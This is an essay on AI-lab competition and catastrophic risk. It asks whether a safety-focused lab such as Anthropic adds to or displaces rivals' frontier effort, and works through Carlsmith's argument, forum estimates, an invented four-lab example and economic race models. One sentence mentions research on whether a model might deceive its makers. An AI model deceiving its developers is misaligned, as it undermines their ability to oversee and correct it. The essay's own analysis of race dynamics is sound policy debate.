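The supporter and the critic agree completely about what the lab does, but the supporter finds two units of safety for every unit of capabilities, while the critic finds one for every fifty.

Neither is necessarily wrong, since d can differ between kinds of work, but each needs a reason for the difference. One reason might be who pays for the work. Customers want a chatbot that doesn't insult them, so another company would probably have provided that sort of safety. Few customers would pay for a study of whether a model might deceive its makers, so another company might not have funded one. But the people who do such studies care about the subject, and many would otherwise be studying it somewhere else.

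### Carlsmith's case

A supporter can avoid equivocating by giving up the claim of full replacement and arguing that the lab adds something to the race but does enough good to make up for it. Joe Carlsmith made this case in 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, as he left a large funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character. The essay discusses his obvious interest in the answer.

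Carlsmith thinks that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain good things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. These include setting good norms for the industry, sharing alignment research on the most capable models, publicly demonstrating frightening AI behaviour, supporting the right regulations and pauses, and switching a great deal of effort to alignment at the right moment. He judges that these outweigh the harm from Anthropic's "marginal role" in speeding up AI and intensifying the race. "Marginal" here means that he is weighing what Anthropic adds, not everything it does. He accepts that its researchers have accelerated capabilities in the past, such as through Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He and the "moderate accelerationists" post therefore agree about some of the history but disagree about how to weigh it.

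Carlsmith's simplest test is to picture the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the version without. But he warns in a footnote that anyone who tries this should also picture what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. More realistically, some of its safety researchers would be arguing for caution inside OpenAI or Google, and others would be at nonprofits or in government. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic has drawn in too much of the field's talent, and he counts it among the reasons to think the company might do net harm. Removing the staff along with the company, which is easy to do, overstates both Anthropic's benefit to safety and the harm it does by advancing capabilities, because its researchers and engineers would still be working somewhere.

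He adds that he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. This narrows the case considerably, because some of the actions on his list, such as supporting a pause, could be very expensive.

Because Carlsmith's case depends on what the company does, people can check part of it against the record. The record on regulation is mixed. Anthropic declined to support the original version of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms from AI. It wanted the state to hold companies liable after a disaster instead of enforcing safety standards in advance. After amendments, it gave the bill weak support, and Amodei wrote to the governor, who vetoed the bill. The "moderate accelerationists" post calls the company's lobbying "actively detrimental to safety", but admits that the bill's supporters saw the letter as one of the most significant developments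 in its favour.

More recent conduct fits Carlsmith's list better. Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. According to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The distinction between gross and net also applies to good deeds, so Anthropic deserves less credit for the accord if the White House would have asked for evaluators anyway.

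Carlsmith's main argument doesn't equivocate, because he never moves from "somebody would hold the place" to "the lab adds nothing". But he does rely on a slot when he considers building superintelligence. He gives this technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and he doesn't think its medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone in building it. The only viable justification, in his view, is that somebody else might build it instead. His defense of a frontier company therefore needs no slot when the company studies models, warns people and sets an example, but it does need one, in the sense of a chance of being first, when the company builds superintelligence. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race.

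Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Someone who relied entirely on the slot argument would keep building as long as their system was less dangerous than the one a replacement lab would build, even if it had a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Amodei's promise suggests that his case rests mainly on the belief that safe AI is possible. The promise also conflicts with his worry about authoritarian states, which would presumably keep building AI after Anthropic stopped.

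### Objections that need no slot

Critics can retreat too, by granting that rivals would have done most of the lab's work but replying that even a small net addition to the risk of extinction is unacceptable. This reply doesn't equivocate or need a precise value for d, but it does assume that the lab increases risk overall. Karnofsky estimates that AI would slow slightly if worried people stayed away, which implies that their participation speeds AI up, but more speed isn't the same as more risk. And if the stakes are so high that adding a tenth of a percentage point of risk is unacceptable, then removing a tenth of a point is well worth doing, and supporters think the lab does that. The objection is valid in form, but it can't settle whether the lab's net effect is good or bad.

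Some critics argue instead that stopping would influence others. One participant in the 2025 argument thought that if Anthropic gave up a business worth billions because it didn't want to cause an extinction, people throughout society would take the danger more seriously, including employees of the other companies. Lifland hopes that a pause in AI research would signal seriousness to China. These arguments don't depend on a slot, since they would hold even if rivals took over every chip and customer. They closely resemble Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which one company's example changes what the others do. A supporter who believes that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices should be able to explain why they would ignore its departure.

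The most radical objection is that imposing such a risk is wrong even if someone else would do it anyway. The same participant compared it to a case in which an assassin is about to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other. Killing that person would save a life, but most people would still call it murder. Another participant had objected that the comparison with murder fails because a murderer's victim would otherwise have lived, while someone else may build dangerous AI if Anthropic doesn't. The assassin case is a good answer to this, since the person you kill would have died anyway.

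The participant who disagreed had better replies. Rules against killing work because nearly everyone keeps them, and people relax them in extreme conditions, as when Allied soldiers fought the Nazis. Few people want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while hostile neighbours keep theirs. And if firm rules are justified because they lead to better results, as the critic had said, people who disagree about results will disagree about the rules too. The critic answered that if people around you started committing murder, you wouldn't be entitled to join in.

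Carlsmith considers a related argument that if every lab races because the others do, all would be better off if all stopped, so perhaps each should act as it wants everyone to act. He rejects this because some developers say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, and one lab's restraint has no influence on them. His reply works against an argument about the results of a shared policy, but it has less force against someone who thinks the act itself is forbidden. Yet Carlsmith also writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He takes this as a reason to support outside limits on every company. He doesn't think it follows that one company should shut down alone, or that nobody who worries about AI should work there.

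Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the objection with an analogy of a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had earlier described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In the analogy, the driver needs to stop, and because there is only one car, braking removes the danger. A defender would say that there are several cars and that everyone is a passenger in all of them. This reply is strong if Häggström is predicting what will happen to the passengers, but weak if he is telling a driver what not to do.

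An absolute rule against imposing risk would forbid ordinary driving, so a critic who relies on such a rule has to say how much risk is too much. That is easy when the probabilities are as high as Carlsmith's. The critic also has to accept that following the rule might leave the world in more danger than breaking it. But once the question is what a lab may do, counting its gross activity is no longer a mistake. Anthropic spent the billion dollars, used the thousands of chips and built the models, even if OpenAI would have done the same a month later.

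## One lab measured four ways

Critics who think an AI lab does more harm than good seldom put a number on the harm, but a critic of Anthropic did so in a forum discussion of Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Another participant had asked everyone to rate the leading labs by their influence on the future per dollar spent, with the worst lab at −100. The critic replied that if an average AI company is at −100, Anthropic is at −75. The units are arbitrary and the critic presented the figures as a guess, but they are specific enough to calculate with.

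### Minus 75 per dollar

Suppose each dollar that Anthropic spends takes a fraction d of a dollar from an average rival. Anthropic's dollar does 75 units of harm, and the rival's missing money would have done 100d units, so the net effect is

−75 + 100d

This comes to −75 if d is 0, −25 if d is 0.5 and +25 if d is 1, and it is positive when d is above 0.75. So someone could agree that every dollar Anthropic spends does harm and still be glad the company exists, if they thought each of those dollars took more than 75 cents from its rivals.

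However, the critic's −75 may already include the effect on rivals, since they explained the guess by saying that Anthropic makes things worse "on net by pushing more competition". If so, adding 100d counts displacement twice, and the verdict is negative whatever the value of d.

That reading also makes Anthropic less different from the average company. Suppose a dollar spent by any of these companies displaces half a dollar of average spending. If an average company's dollar has a net effect of −100, it must do 200 units of harm and displace 100. Anthropic's dollar also displaces 100, so it must do 175 units of harm to have a net effect of −75. Anthropic would then be only an eighth safer per dollar than the average company, instead of a quarter.

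The critic's other remarks don't settle the question. They thought most AI companies care perhaps 10 percent as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic 15 percent. If harm were proportional to the missing care, Anthropic would be at about −94, and on the first reading it would need a d above 0.94. The critic also called −75 a median. They saw a significant chance, though less than 50 percent, that Anthropic is the worst company, because its concern for safety might reassure people and so prevent good regulation. A median doesn't reflect how bad the worse outcomes are. With a 70 percent chance of −75 and a 30 percent chance of −150, the median is still −75, but the average is −97.5, and d would have to be 0.975 to offset it.

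Another participant gave no figures because their uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, but they were sure all the numbers were negative. They thought Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI because it was the most effective at getting people who worry about extinction to sell out. If Anthropic does more harm per dollar than its rivals, even full replacement makes things worse, and d would have to exceed 1 to offset the harm.

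Counting harm per dollar can also make small labs look worse than big ones, as the person who asked the question noticed, because a small lab adds one competitor just as a big lab does. If an extra competitor does 30 billion units of harm regardless of its spending, a lab that spends $1 billion does 30 units of harm per dollar, while a lab that spends $30 billion does 1. The questioner suggested imagining that all the labs were the same size. That makes the ratings fairer to small labs, but it doesn't tell us how harmful an extra competitor is, which is a large part of what critics and supporters disagree about.

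### An invented lab

The following example treats entry separately. All of its numbers are invented.

Three labs each have a one-in-three chance of building the first dangerous system, and each has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is therefore 20 percent. A fourth lab, E, enters. E is more careful, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and it takes a 25 percent chance of being first, which leaves the others with 25 percent each. If nothing else changes, the risk becomes

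0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

But E's entry also intensifies the race. Suppose this makes every lab more dangerous, E included, in proportion to how much E adds to the total effort. If E adds its whole amount (d = 0), all risk rises by 24 percent, and if it only replaces others' effort (d = 1), risk doesn't rise at all:

R = 17.5% × [1 + 0.24(1 − d)]

Three analysts study E and agree on every fact. E ranks third, and the lab that used to be third is now fourth. E has sales of $10 billion, $8 billion of which would otherwise have gone to its rivals. It employs 1,000 researchers, and its rivals employ 300 fewer than they would have without E. Each analyst puts a different one of these facts into the formula.

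| What the analyst measures | d | R | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place in the top three | 1 | 17.5% | 2.5 points lower |
| Revenue | 0.8 | 18.3% | 1.7 points lower |
| Researchers | 0.3 | 20.4% | 0.4 points higher |

The break-even point is a d of about 0.40. The first two analysts will report that E has made the world safer and the third that it has made the world more dangerous, though none of them has made a factual or arithmetic error.

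They have all put the wrong quantity into the formula. The race intensifies because of more frontier effort, meaning the work that brings dangerous systems closer. Rank, revenue and headcount are only proxies for that effort, and rank is a very poor one, since its d is 1 even if E's entry leaves the other labs' research unchanged.

Revenue is a better guide, but we have to convert it into research spending. Suppose E spends $4 billion of its $10 billion revenue on frontier research, and its rivals cut their own research by 20 cents for each dollar of sales they lose. Their $8 billion in lost sales leads them to cut $1.6 billion, so d for research spending is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4. This is almost exactly the break-even point, so the 1.7-point benefit disappears. If the rivals cut only 10 cents per dollar, d is 0.2 and the risk is 20.9 percent.

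Headcount needs converting too, and the correction may go the other way. Suppose the 300 researchers the rivals lack are experienced people who now work for E, and each does as much work as two of E's other recruits. E's staff then count as 700 + 600 = 1,300 ordinary researchers, and its rivals lack 600. That makes d about 0.46 and the risk 19.8 percent, so the analyst who counted researchers would have to reverse their conclusion.

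After these corrections, the revenue and headcount figures give 0.4 and 0.46, much closer together than 0.8 and 0.3. Real figures may not converge like this, but when two measures of displacement disagree, it makes sense to check how each translates into research before deciding someone has the facts wrong.

### The fourth measure

The table omits E's 25 percent chance of being first because the formula already includes it. The 17.5 percent depends on E taking that chance from the other labs.

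E's 25 percent chance of being first can't be used to work out d, though it's an easy mistake to make. Setting d to 1 because E's whole chance came from its rivals gives 17.5 percent. But the labs' chances always add up to 100 percent, so E's chance would have come from its rivals even if E had doubled the world's research effort. Entering the 25 percent itself as d gives about 20.7 percent, which is meaningless because a 25 percent chance of winning doesn't correspond to 25 percent of any lab's research.

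As a separate input, E's chance of being first matters a great deal:

| E's chance of being first | R before the race intensifies | d needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.78 |
| 25% | 17.5% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 16% | Any d from 0 upward |

A supporter would like E to have a high chance of being first while adding little to frontier effort. E can do both if it does better research with the same resources or gets most of its resources from rivals. Otherwise the two goals conflict, because a lab usually improves its chance by doing more work. Anyone who claims that E achieves both should explain how.

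The example also keeps the other labs' basic risk at 20 percent. Amodei would object to that, because he thinks the chance of disaster isn't fixed but depends on how developers behave. If E's example made its rivals careful enough to lower their risk to 18 percent, the overall risk before the race intensified would be 16 percent, and E would be worth having even at d = 0. If E's arrival made them careless enough to raise their risk to 22 percent, on top of the general effect of more effort, E would need a d of about 0.78. A two-point change in the rivals' risk, in either direction, matters as much here as a 15-point difference in E's chance of being first.

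### How much does another lab intensify the race?

The 24 percent is the least certain number in the example. If it were 10 percent, E would lower the risk whichever d one used. If it were 50 percent, E would lower the risk only if d were above 0.71. The analyst who used revenue would still approve of E, but under either corrected figure, 0.4 or 0.46, E would raise the risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model in which AI labs compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making its AI systems more capable. Gan sets up the model so that three competing labs put half their computing power into this research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a deliberately high figure from the AI Futures Project. The chance falls to 53 percent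 with two labs and rises to 81 percent with four.

So the third lab multiplies the risk by about 1.42 and the fourth by only 1.08. If we replace 0.24 in the example with 0.42, E needs a d above 0.66. If we use 0.08, E doesn't need to displace anyone. The fourth lab matters so little mainly because the model doesn't let a lab put more than 95 percent of its computing power into research. With four labs, each one is already at that limit and can't race any harder.

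In this model, labs race harder in larger groups for two reasons. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger it creates, which is a third with three labs and a quarter with four. Each added lab also gives the others one more rival from which they could win the prize. Gan at first assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the group grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

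Gan assumes that every new lab has its own computing power, so it takes none from the others and d for compute is 0. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so a new firm takes all its resources from the others and d for inputs is 1. A new firm still raises risk, because firms in a more divided industry put more of the pool into speed and less into safety.

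That is a serious problem for the invented formula, which assumes that full replacement adds nothing to the race. If dividing a fixed pool among four labs instead of three raised all risk by 15 percent, E's entry would raise the total from 20 percent to 20.1 percent even at d = 1. A supporter who proved that a lab's staff, chips and money all came from its rivals would still have to show that the lab's caution reduced risk more than the extra division increased it.

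A careful entrant might also slow the race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of these economists work, explains that if one firm in their model can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. The multiplier in the example could then fall below 1, and at 0.9 the risk with E would be under 16 percent.

### Writing the claim out in full

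Many of these disagreements would be shorter if people stated their claims more completely. A claim about what a lab displaces needs six things:

1. The decision that goes the other way, such as founding the lab, closing it or pausing its training runs.
2. The date of that decision.
3. The thing that other developers lose or gain, and its unit, such as dollars of research spending or hours of chip time.
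4. The developers who lose or gain it.
5. The period over which one counts.
6. The link to risk, meaning how that loss or gain changes the chance of a catastrophe.

Some people already write nearly this precisely. In their estimate of how far a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, Gould and Bostock name the rule, the model they used and the result in days. They also explain that the delay isn't longer because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind. To relate the delay to risk, they compare it with the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger.

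Claims about a single lab are usually vaguer. Fudan University, in an account of a 2026 report by Anthropic, gives the company's position that a pause by one laboratory "would accomplish much less" than a coordinated one. Supporters of safety-motivated labs often say something similar. But it could refer to almost any pause, and it doesn't specify what there would be less of. A supporter who wanted to be clear could write this instead, with figures that are only placeholders:

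> If Anthropic stops all frontier training runs throughout 2027 but keeps its staff and keeps selling its existing models, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI will together use at least 60 extra hours of chip time on frontier training that year for every 100 that Anthropic gives up. Partly for that reason, Anthropic's pause will reduce the chance of a catastrophe by less than a third as much as a pause by all five companies would.

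Written this way, the claim has two parts, and one can be true without the other. In Gan's model, one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, and the other two slow down as well, from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent. The first lab cuts its research by about 50 percentage points and its rivals cut theirs by 30 between them, so d for research is about −0.6. Yet the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 57 percent. It would fall to 6 percent if all three labs had to follow the same rule, so one lab's restraint achieves about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule does. "Much less" is therefore correct in this model, even though nobody takes the lab's place.

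The −0.6 figure isn't a reliable estimate for the real industry, because the labs in Gan's model can't hire each other's staff or rent each other's chips, which are the main ways a real rival would fill a gap. Even the direction of the response depends on how much commercial leadership is worth. When one of three equally fast labs slows down a little, the others slow down too if leadership is worth more than three times what each lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times.

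The sentence also has to specify which kind of pause it refers to. A claim about the conditional pause Irving defends should define what would count as other companies following. Irving points out that a conditional promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies tend not to do.

For a vague sentence on the critics' side, we can go back to the person who guessed −75 and thought that Anthropic was making things worse by adding to the competition. A full version might be as follows, again with placeholder figures:

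> OpenAI, Google and Meta together spent at least $50 billion more on frontier research between 2021 and the end of 2026 than they would have if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI instead of starting a new company in 2021. This extra spending will bring forward the first system able to cause a catastrophe by at least a year, and losing that year will raise the chance of a catastrophe by more than Anthropic's safety work lowers it.

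This version is much easier to argue with than the original. Company budgets and internal plans from before and after Anthropic's releases would help test the $50 billion figure. The early launch of ChatGPT is some evidence for the timing claim, but it moved one product by three or four months, while the critic claims that the arrival of a dangerous system changed by a year. The final comparison is the hardest to support, because the critic has to estimate the value of a year of safety research and of Anthropic's own contribution in the same unit.

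The supporter's sentence and the critic's sentence could both be true. Competitors that spent more because Anthropic appeared in 2021 might also take over much of its work if it paused in 2027.
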